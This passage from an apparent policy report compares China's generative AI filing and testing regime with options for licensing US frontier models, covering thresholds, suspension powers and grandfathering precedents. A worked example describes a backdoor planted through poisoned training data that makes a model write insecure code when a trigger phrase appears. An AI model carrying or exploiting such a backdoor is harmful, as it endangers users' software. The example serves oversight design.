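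The CAC instead built a stricter procedure on top of the old one. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced it together from official documents and 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. It usually runs as follows:

1. The company completes the ordinary algorithm filing.
2. It submits a longer security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
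3. It gives the provincial cyberspace office accounts for testing the model before launch.
4. If the answers don't satisfy officials, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
5. Officials accept the filing, and the company can open the service to the public.

The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward documents to the central CAC. Practice may differ between provinces.

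How long this takes is also uncertain. The 30-day limit was written for the algorithm filing, and the Interim Measures set no separate deadline for testing a model. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but some companies may keep doing so for a long time.

Companies whose products only call a model someone else has filed face lighter requirements. They register with a local cyberspace office and display the model's name and filing number. Pi and colleagues describe this registration as mainly record-keeping, with no substantive review beforehand. Officials can therefore focus on the model instead of repeating the full review for every app built on it.

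### Why a filing can act as permission

Bit Wise quotes two scholars who reached opposite conclusions about the generative AI filing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model.

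Later evidence favors Sheehan. Pi and colleagues call the system "pre-market approval" and write that launching a service without a filing number is illegal. A company that does so risks a forced takedown and fines, and some app stores won't list a new AI app without a number. An American drug trial can start if officials don't object in time, but a Chinese chatbot can't launch that way, so in effect the company bears the burden of proof.

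Regulators probably still use the word "filing" because China's Administrative Licensing Law doesn't let ministries create new licenses through their own rules, and both the 2022 rules and the Interim Measures are ministry rules. The label puts companies at a disadvantage, because that law entitles license applicants to a decision by a deadline and written reasons for a refusal. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the in-person consultations and testing in the generative AI procedure, so a company stuck at that stage has little to appeal against.

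### What reviewers look for

A national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025 describes the tests. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard, DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company were among the organizations that drafted it. A company should prepare three sets of questions and update them every month:

- at least 2,000 questions that try to draw out prohibited or harmful content;
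- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer;
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture.

The last set keeps a company from passing by making its model refuse everything that touches on politics.

At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion, promoting terrorism and spreading false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The remaining two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

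The list doesn't include a model helping someone hack a network or build a biological weapon, or escaping its developer's control. Some answers that give such help might count as endangering national security, but the standard doesn't require testing whether the model can do any of these things. It does call for companies to check for backdoors and watch for malicious inputs, but these measures mostly protect the service from attackers.

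The 90 percent pass mark also suits content control better than catastrophic risk. A model could give prohibited answers to 200 of 2,000 questions and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but if a model gave usable weapon instructions one time in ten, an attacker could get them by asking repeatedly.

Officials don't publish their own tests, so they may look for dangers the standard leaves out. But everyone whom Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 expected content to be the main concern.

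### What falls outside

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer therefore needs no filing to train a frontier model, use it internally or sell it only abroad. Bit Wise suggests some companies may launch overseas first while they wait for acceptance at home.

It is unclear whether products for business customers count as public, though reviewers have reportedly treated some of them that way. The filing doesn't cover foreigners who download a Chinese model's weights and run them.

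According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), China's rules cover AI output more completely than any other country's but don't cover agents at all.

### Growth and new rules since 2025

The number of filed services has risen quickly. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported 346 at the end of March 2025. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported that 748 services had completed the filing by the end of that year, and 435 apps or functions had completed the lighter registration. The latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 1,245 filings and 955 registrations as of October 31, 2026.

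These figures are counts of services, most of which are not frontier models. They show that a government can process many filings, 133 in September and October alone, but not that it could examine dangerous capabilities as quickly. In 2024, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the volume and considering reserving the full review for high-risk models.

China has also added to the rules around the filing:

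- Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata.
- An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes it as adding requirements for AI ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments.
- The CAC drafted rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personalities, such as companion chatbots. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* lists such services as part of the current framework, and the CAC accepted one under the generative AI filing in September or October.

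China still has no single AI law that would turn the filing into a formal license.

### Grounds for stopping a service

Officials have several ways to stop a service that is already running, but few of them involve canceling its filing.

| Provision | What triggers it | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 rules, Article 33 | The provider got its filing by hiding facts or submitting false material | Cancel the filing and issue a warning; in grave cases, suspend updates and impose a fine |
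| 2022 rules, Article 33 | The provider has lost its business license, or officials have closed its website, for grave violations | Cancel the filing |
| 2022 rules, Article 31 | The provider broke certain duties, such as filing or checking its algorithms | Order a correction; if the provider refuses or the case is grave, suspend updates and impose a fine |
| Interim Measures, Article 21 | The provider broke the Measures and no other law sets the penalty | Order a correction; if the provider refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service |
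| Interim Measures, Article 20 | A service from abroad breaks Chinese rules | Have other agencies block it or take other measures |

Canceling a filing could itself stop a service only when the ground is fraud in the application. When a company has already lost its business license or its website, canceling the filing only updates the register. The suspension order in Article 21 doesn't mention the filing, so it resembles a standalone order more than the suspension of an aircraft's type certificate. The fines in the 2022 rules are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000).

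Under these provisions, officials can't suspend a filing just because new evidence shows that a model is dangerous. They would first have to find a violation. That might not be hard, since Article 4 of the Interim Measures forbids endangering others' physical or psychological well-being, and its ban on prohibited content covers threats to national security. But the Measures don't specify what a developer would have to prove to get a suspended service back online.

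### Documented removals and penalties

Chinese regulators often remove AI products, mostly small ones. In a 2025 campaign they dealt with more than 3,500 noncompliant products in about two months, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that about 2,700 AI agents had been taken down in Shanghai. The regulator's targets there included unregistered services, apps that digitally undress people, and unauthorized voice cloning.

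A second campaign began in April 2026. Its first phase covered poor labeling, weak content filters and developers' failure to file or register large models, according to Economic Daily's *清理违法违规信息600余万条 中央网信办出手整治AI应用乱象* (2026). The second phase focused on false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the authorities removed or penalized 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps.

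Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes two companies that offered AI services without a security assessment. A Sichuan company offered AI chat and image generation through a small app inside WeChat, also without the required labels. Regulators ordered the app offline. A Jiangsu company ran two websites that gave users access to several companies' models. Regulators warned it and ordered it to correct the problem. The labeling failures may explain why regulators treated the first company more harshly, but the notice doesn't say so.

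There is no public record of Chinese regulators taking a frontier model offline by suspending or canceling its filing. Leading developers have faced milder action. In May 2025, a government cybersecurity center named 35 apps, including Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's chatbot, that it said had collected personal data illegally (OECD, *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi*, 2025). Moonshot has since released several more models.

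The public record probably understates the CAC's influence. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't count the models it has held back. Bit Wise also reports that officials seem to stay in contact with providers after launch, which would let them ask for a change without issuing an order. Such requests could be effective, but they would leave no published standard or decision to review, as with OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 in the United States.

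### Licensing or censorship

People who see the filing as a license in effect emphasize that, before launch, the CAC can test a model, demand changes and keep the service from the public. Pi and colleagues add that regulators have repeatedly extended the system to new technologies instead of building a new one. The CAC could require tests for hacking or biological weapons in the same way. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that China may be the country best equipped to adapt as developers change how they build frontier models, partly because its regulators already have experience with leading models.

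Those who see the filing system mainly as censorship can point to the questions reviewers ask and the posts that campaigns remove. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* found in early 2025 that few Chinese rules targeted frontier AI. The standard that took effect in November 2025 added detailed tests, but they still measure the content a model produces much more than what it could help someone do.

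The two views are compatible, because one describes the power officials have and the other describes what they use it for. For public services, the filing works as prior permission. The evidence that it works as a revocable license is much weaker, since the rules offer few grounds for canceling a filing and no known case involves a frontier model. China therefore shows how officials can hold back a launch, but offers little evidence about whether a license makes it easier to halt a dangerous model that people already use.

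Adding safety tests would also require people who can run them. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify the technical material they already receive, which is mostly about content.

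## What a license would attach to: model, developer, training run or data center

An American license that covered only public releases would miss models that developers use internally, as China's generative AI filing does. Congress could also license the company that develops the models, each large training run, or the data centers that house the chips. The choice determines what officials can examine in advance and what stops if they suspend the license.

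### A certificate for the model

A model license would resemble an aircraft's type certificate. The regulator would examine the finished model, including its dangerous abilities and how easily users can get around its safeguards, and the developer would need approval before release. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act takes this approach and relies on private verification organizations for the assessments. A similar 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have required developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

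If the regulator suspended a model license, nobody could lawfully offer that model, but the developer's other models would stay online. A developer could avoid needing a license by keeping its best model in-house, where it might use the model to help build a successor. The developer could also alter a suspended model slightly and present the result as a new one.

### A license for the company

A developer license would resemble an airline's operating certificate, which the FAA grants after reviewing how the airline trains crews and maintains its fleet. The regulator would examine how the company protects its weights, tests its models and decides whether to launch them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three more things to examine: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how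 the company divides its computing power.

The company would need the license before training or running any covered model, and would have to renew it periodically. Suspending the license could stop the company's internal work as well as its sales. But it would also take down models with nothing wrong with them, so officials might hesitate to suspend a company with hundreds of millions of users. They could more easily add a condition to the license, such as a ban on using one model.

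A company could try to avoid the licensing rules by moving work to an affiliate or selling its model weights to an unlicensed partner, so the law would have to cover corporate groups and transfers of weights.

### Permission for a training run

Nuclear regulators traditionally licensed reactors in two steps, with a permit to build and then a license to operate. Permission for a training run would resemble the construction permit, or the FDA's authorization of a drug trial. Because the model doesn't exist yet, the regulator would examine the developer's plan: how much computing the run will use, how the developer will protect the weights, which tests it will do during training, and which results would make it stop the run.

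If the license attached to the training run, suspending it would stop the run. The developer could save the weights and resume later, and no customers would lose anything. Unlike a license that applies only at release, a training license would let officials stop a dangerous model before it exists, but they would have nothing to suspend once training was over.

By the time a model is ready for release, its developer may have spent a great deal of money on it, which puts pressure on whoever decides about the release. In January 1984, a federal licensing board refused to let the nearly finished Byron reactors in Illinois operate because it doubted the quality of their construction. The board approved them that October after further inspections.

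A developer could avoid needing permission by keeping a run just below the threshold, splitting it into stages that look like separate projects, or training abroad.

### A license for the data center

The closest precedent for licensing a data center is a reactor's operating license, which applies to a particular facility. The regulator would examine the site's chips, security, customers and shutdown procedures before it opened or expanded. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to some controls in data centers, including switches that disable chips and limits on the connections between them.

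Suspending a data center's license would stop all computing there, including work for hospitals and banks that rent the same machines. A license condition barring the site from running a named model would do much less damage. But the operator would have to recognize the model to comply, and a customer could move the weights to another site, a foreign data center or several facilities too small to need a license.

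### One fault under four licenses

Suppose a developer trains a base model and fine-tunes it into three products: a general assistant, a coding tool and a medical adviser. It also trains the base model further to make a stronger version that only its researchers use. A cloud company hosts copies of the three products in its data centers.

Investigators then discover that somebody planted documents in the training data. Whenever a certain phrase appears in a request, the base model writes software with a hidden security hole. All four versions inherited this behavior. (Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in 2024 that such a backdoor can survive later safety training.)

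The table assumes that the country has only one of the four licenses and that the regulator suspends it.

| Suspended license | Products on the developer's servers | Copies at the cloud company | Stronger internal version | New training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model license, required only for release | Stop | Stop, if the license binds everyone who offers the model | Keeps running | Continues |
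| Developer license | Stop | Keep running, unless the law makes the cloud company stop too | Stops | Stops |
| Training-run permission | Keep running | Keep running | Keeps running | Stops |
| License for the developer's main data center | Stop there, but can move elsewhere | Keep running | Stops there, but can move elsewhere | Stops there, but can move elsewhere |

None of the four licenses would reliably stop everything. A training-run license would help least because the fault was discovered after training, although a review of the training data might have caught the planted documents.

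The effect of suspending a model license would also depend on how the rules were written. If each product had its own license, the regulator would have to suspend three, and the developer might argue that investigators had tested only one. If all three products were licensed as versions of the same base model, one suspension would cover them all, just as suspending the DC-10's type certificate grounded every American DC-10.

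A carefully written halt order could reach further than any of these licenses. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary restrict internal use and training as well as release. By default, an order would cover fine-tuned versions of the named model. It would also bind anyone who knew about the order and acted in concert with the developer, which could include the cloud company. It would automatically cover models trained on the named model's answers only if they were developed after the order took effect.

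### Computing power as a trigger

A licensing law also needs a trigger, a rule for deciding which models or companies it covers. Bills often use training compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins. A common approximation for language models is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For a model with 200 billion weights and 60 trillion tokens, *C* is 7.2 × 10^25, which is below a threshold of 10^26. If the developer then spends another 3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and training reinforces what worked, the total rises to 1.02 × 10^26. Whether the model needs a license then depends on whether the law counts that later training.

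The July text of the FRONTIER Act does count it, and sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. That threshold would still miss many of the year's leading models. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

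The threshold could still be useful despite the disclosure. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The threshold might therefore cover the strongest models but miss capable ones just below them. The bill's emergency orders wouldn't reach those models either, because the orders must start from a model above the threshold.

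The gap would probably grow, because the July text lets the regulator raise the threshold but never lower it. The regulator would have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, even though such gains are a reason to lower the threshold. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If he is right, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations. Another improvement of the same size would reduce that to about 3.3 × 10^25, well below the threshold.

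Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently.

David Sacks objects that the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOPs, would burden small companies. In October he wrote that a draft bill using it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On November 30 he argued that it is about 100 times below the leading models (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Kaplan's figures, published four days later, put most of the 2026 Claude models less than ten times above it. But Sacks has a point about start-ups. Training runs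 of that size get cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover companies far from the frontier unless coverage also depended on company size.

### Money and test results as triggers

Revenue alone is a poor measure of a developer's size. The Great American AI Act, a federal bill drafted in June 2026, added a revenue threshold to its definition of a frontier developer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* argued that a rich laboratory with nothing to sell could then train frontier models without any obligations under the bill.

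The July FRONTIER text responds by sorting developers into three tiers. Any developer that trains a model above the compute line has basic duties, whatever its revenue. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. This only partly closes the loophole, although *Congress moves at tech pace* treats it as fixed. A company must pass both tests to count as large, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

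A major developer can't easily hide its spending. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A spending test would cover Anthropic even if all its training runs stayed below 10^26. But spending is a poor guide to which of a company's models is dangerous, and a small team with a very efficient method could stay under the spending limit.

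Capability tests measure the danger more directly than training compute does. A law could require a license for any model that, say, completes a set of difficult cyberattacks. But the developer has to train the model before anyone can test it, so the result comes too late to decide whether the training run needed permission. Somebody also has to choose which of thousands of models to test. A low compute threshold could be used to select them, and the test results could then determine which models need a license.

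Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, is an earlier signal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan writes that the measure can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

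Developers could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a highly capable model could never use the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it is.

Whether a license is required could depend on planned compute for a training run, test results for a model, spending for a developer, and the number and speed of the chips for a data center.

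### When a changed model needs fresh approval

Developers update their models often. If a developer updates three products every month and each update needs a 30-day review, the regulator has to make 36 decisions a year for that developer, and each product is under review almost all the time. If updates never need review, a developer could get a weak model approved and then make it much stronger.

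Aviation has the same difficulty. A manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if it changes a design so extensively that the FAA would have to investigate nearly all of it again. The FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to a certificate it had issued for the original 737 in 1967. During development, Boeing gave flight-control software called MCAS more power to push the nose down. Key FAA officials didn't know the full extent of the change, and MCAS later contributed to the plane's two fatal crashes.

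The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change to a model's deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are publishing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. The developer would have to publish a report by the time it deployed the change, but wouldn't need approval. The regulator would have 180 days after enactment to write more detailed criteria.

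Those criteria should also cover further training, because the definition focuses on deployment. A developer that put a model through months of reinforcement learning and offered it through the same app might argue that its deployment had not changed. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 suggests how much a model could change without better pretraining.

A compute-based rule would be easier to apply. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold catches major retraining but misses cheap changes that matter. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200.

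A licensing law could sort changes by their effect instead:

- Fresh approval before release would make sense for new pretraining, a large gain on dangerous-capability tests, publication of the weights, or the removal of a safeguard.
- A notice would be enough for a faster or cheaper version with the same test results.
- A repair that closed a jailbreak could go live immediately and get its review afterward, since making the developer wait would leave customers with the flawed version.

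Since 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device itself, so the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. An AI developer could similarly get permission for monthly updates as long as each one passed agreed tests and stayed within agreed limits. The regulator would need to check some of the results itself, because the developer would be deciding whether its own update stayed within the plan.

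### Chip records and customer checks

A license for a model or a training run works only if the regulator can find developers that never applied. Records of chips and cloud customers could help. Barnett and colleagues think it is already technically feasible to track chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors, but they give their lowest readiness rating to chips that report their own location.

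President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told owners to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at 40 percent of that capacity, a cluster would need about 29 days to complete 10^26 operations. If Congress lowered the training threshold to 10^25 operations, a cluster a tenth as large could cross it in the same time without having to be reported.

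Many developers rent chips instead of owning them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large AI training runs. With similar checks on all large customers, a regulator could learn who had rented enough computing power to need a license and whom to contact during a halt. But a customer could split a training run among several cloud companies or rent through shell companies, so the regulator would have to combine the companies' records. The regulator also couldn't determine from a customer's identity which model was running on the chips.

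In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want developers to log that information themselves. Each entry would record the chips, hours, user and model behind a piece of work, and auditors would check the logs. They estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. If a developer had a million chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 6 percent of a year's computing would still be enough for seven training runs of 10^26 operations each. Auditors could use such logs to tell whether a company had cut its research substantially, but not to rule out a single forbidden run.

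Kaplan's disclosure makes this worse. backslashN worries that plans to monitor large clusters will fail if frontier models need less computing than their designers assumed. Nesov answers that whether they fail depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities require, which nobody outside the companies knows.

Officials could also require permission for the chips themselves. A bill in the U.S. Senate would require a license to export certain chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country. Refusing a license can keep a foreign data center from growing, but suspending one wouldn't switch off chips that had already arrived.

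### Combining the licenses

A model license and a developer license would complement each other in the backdoor example. The developer license could require the company to stop all internal use of any model whose license the regulator suspends. Suspending the base model's license would then stop the three products, the cloud copies and the internal version, while the developer's unrelated models could stay online. The regulator would suspend the developer license only for a failure by the company, such as hiding test results.

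Salvador's aviation-style design requires permission to train a model and approval to deploy it. Officials could intervene before a dangerous model exists, but developers would have to reveal research plans and might wait for permission to run experiments that turn out to be harmless. A duty to notify the regulator of large training runs would burden developers less, but officials would need a separate power to stop one.

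Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King outlined a broader system in April 2024. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would vet their customers and report large purchases. Developers would notify an oversight body before training a frontier model and would need a license to deploy it. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate that December, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

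Recent proposals focus more on what happens inside companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside them and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow or how much developers put into building new models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) similarly combines risk assessments and testing with embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. These designs can deal with a dangerous model that no customer ever uses. But they require officials to judge research still under way, which is harder than testing a finished product.

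Every added permission gives officials more work and another opportunity to delay a company they dislike. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a mandatory evaluation has force only if the evaluator has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that even this bill, which requires no model approvals, would make a new regulator define substantial modifications, review thresholds, read incident reports and license auditors. Reviewing companies would take less work. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts roughly five companies in the bill's top tier, so reviewing each twice a year would require about ten decisions, while reviewing monthly updates to just one developer's three products would require 36.

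## What happens to models already in use when licensing begins

If Congress passed a licensing law for frontier models, hundreds of millions of people would already be using models that no regulator had approved. The law could treat those models in four ways:

- exempt them for good, which lawyers call grandfathering;
- give developers a deadline to comply;
- let the models stay in use while a regulator reviews them;
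- take them offline until the regulator approves them.

A model exempted because it was already in use has no license, so officials who can only suspend licenses couldn't halt it, even if it were the most widely used model in the country.

Congress and federal agencies have tried all four approaches with other products.

| Products already in use | Treatment | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs cleared from 1938 to 1962 | Review while on sale | Five proceedings still open in 2026 |
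| Chemicals in use in the late 1970s | Exemption | A review program with deadlines only in 2016 |
| Medical devices sold before 1976 | Exemption until the FDA demanded applications | Some high-risk types still avoided full approval in 2011 |
| Reactors licensed before 1975 | Review while running | Last general issues closed in 1995 |
| E-cigarettes on sale in August 2016 | Deadline to apply, then review while on sale | Applications still pending a decade later |
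| Synthetic-nicotine products on sale in April 2022 | Removal within 90 days unless authorized | FDA now tolerates some unauthorized products |

### Who gains from an exemption

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before manufacturing a new chemical, but it exempted more than 62,000 existing chemicals from review. Bergeson and Engler (2026) write in *TSCA Chemical Safety* that people mistook this exemption for approval, and that manufacturers spent decades building complicated supply chains around the exempt chemicals.

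The EPA could still restrict an existing chemical, but it had to prove the restriction was justified. It banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later. In the law's first 40 years, the agency issued only one final, enforceable rule restricting an existing chemical under its main power to do so, according to Mondaq's *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*.

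In 2016 Congress set enforceable deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals and made industry pay fees toward the work, according to Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2026). The EPA started with ten chemicals. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell more recently counted 38 being evaluated or regulated, about 0.06 percent of the original 62,000, and said the agency was behind schedule. The EPA banned one type of asbestos again in 2024, but a challenge to the ban was still before an appeals court in mid-2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*.

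An exemption helps established companies because only later competitors have to pay for a review. Under the 2009 tobacco law, a cigarette brand that was on sale by February 15, 2007 needs no authorization, but a company with a new kind of product has to show that selling it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". If an AI law exempted existing models, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a similar advantage over a developer that finished its first frontier model a month after the cutoff.

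Companies also have a reason to keep exempt products in use. In 2006 the economist Robert Stavins reviewed American environmental rules that are stricter for new factories and cars than for old ones. He concluded that such rules slow the replacement of old equipment and can even increase pollution.

### New products judged against old ones

When Congress created a system for regulating medical devices in 1976, it let the FDA clear a new device that was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. O'Reilly, who helped write the law, recalls in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* (2019) that its drafters intended this comparison as a transitional measure.

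Showing equivalence to an older device became the usual route to market for new medical devices. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that the FDA was clearing most devices as equivalent to pre-1976 ones, without direct evidence that they were safe and effective, and had not yet put the high-risk devices from before 1976 through full approval. A year earlier, GAO had suggested that Congress let the FDA compare new devices with current ones instead. In 2011, manufacturers could still use the equivalence route for 25 types of device in the highest risk class, according to the National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* says that showing equivalence usually doesn't require clinical data. In 2015, the FDA found equivalence in 85 percent of the submissions it accepted for review.

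In 2013, Brent Ardaugh and colleagues traced the chain of comparisons behind a metal-on-metal hip implant through 95 other devices. The manufacturer had recalled the implant in 2010.

An AI regulator would create the same kind of chain if it licensed any model that was about as safe as those already available. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other public models was relevant to the June halt, but it is a poor licensing standard if nobody has reviewed the other models. If each new version can be 10 percent riskier than the previous one and still count as equivalent, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original (1.1^10). A developer that released a version every two months could reach that level in 20 months.

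### How a backlog becomes permission

After Congress required proof that drugs work, the FDA had to reconsider the drugs it had cleared only for safety since 1938. About 4,000 were still on the market, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. From 1966 to 1969, thirty panels of six experts examined about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. The panels rated only 12 percent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed.

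The FDA took much longer to turn those ratings into decisions, because companies could submit more data, demand hearings and sue. By 1984 the agency had finished 98 percent of the program and found about one-third of the drugs ineffective. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision, dated May 27, 2026, on a group of hormone tablets, more than 63 years after the law changed. Five proceedings remain open, including one on amphetamines, and companies may keep selling the drugs in the meantime.

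Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) recounts a similar history for e-cigarettes. When the FDA extended the tobacco law to them in 2016, every e-cigarette on the market lacked the authorization it now needed. The agency gave manufacturers two years to apply and let them keep selling for another year during the review. In 2017 it moved the application deadline to 2022 and let products stay on sale until it reached a decision. A federal court struck down that extension in 2019 and eventually set a deadline of September 9, 2020, after which products could stay on sale for up to a year during the review.

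GAO's *Tobacco Products* reports that the FDA received over 25 million tobacco applications in 2020 and 2021, compared with just over 1,000 in the previous two years. One e-liquid company's rejected application covered about 17 million products, according to CSP Daily News' *FDA Reviews 99% of Tobacco Applications*. The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide, but its reviews took an average of 507 days from 2018 through 2025, and at the end of that period it still hadn't finished almost 132,000 of the 2020 and 2021 applications. Juul applied in July 2020. The FDA ordered its products off the market in 2022, but the order never took lasting effect. The products stayed on sale, and the FDA authorized them five years after Juul applied.

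In May 2026 the FDA gave companies with pending applications more explicit protection. *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026) says the agency generally won't prioritize action against e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose applications have passed an initial check for completeness. The FDA called these products illegal but promised to publish a list of them. Two months earlier, the acting director of its tobacco center had warned that such a list could help companies sell products that had undergone no scientific review.

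Health groups sued the FDA in July for allowing unauthorized vaping products (Reuters, *US FDA sued for allowing unauthorized vaping products*, 2026). The maker of one flavored brand wants to defend the policy and has told the court that a reversal could push its products off shelves (Law360, *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*). Delay also hurts companies that wait for permission. Altria (2026) complains that even products in a new pilot program were authorized long after the 180-day deadline.

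Rejecting applications quickly is also legally risky. In August 2026 an appeals court held that the FDA's repeated denials of flavored e-cigarettes amounted to a rule it should have opened to public comment, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*. An AI regulator facing many similar applications would do better to publish its standard before ruling on them.

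Congress tried to prevent another backlog when it brought synthetic nicotine under the law in 2022. Companies had 30 days to apply. After 90 days, any product without authorization became illegal, even if its application was pending. But the FDA's 2026 policy covers nicotine from any source, so the agency now tolerates some products that Congress meant to remove. The FDA says it lacks the resources to pursue every unauthorized product.

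A similar cut-off would be easier to enforce against hosted frontier models, because only a few companies offer them. The size of the backlog would depend on whether each fine-tuned version needed its own application.

### Reviewing older reactors while they ran

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began comparing older reactors with its then-current licensing requirements. Case (1977) presented the program to the commissioners in *Systematic Evaluation of Operating Reactors*. NRC's *Issue 156 Systematic Evaluation Program Settlement Foundations and Buried Equipment* describes how staff kept the work manageable. They started with 51 plants and listed 137 issues on which the requirements had changed significantly. They then examined ten plants in detail and found that 27 of the issues needed some correction at one or more of those plants.

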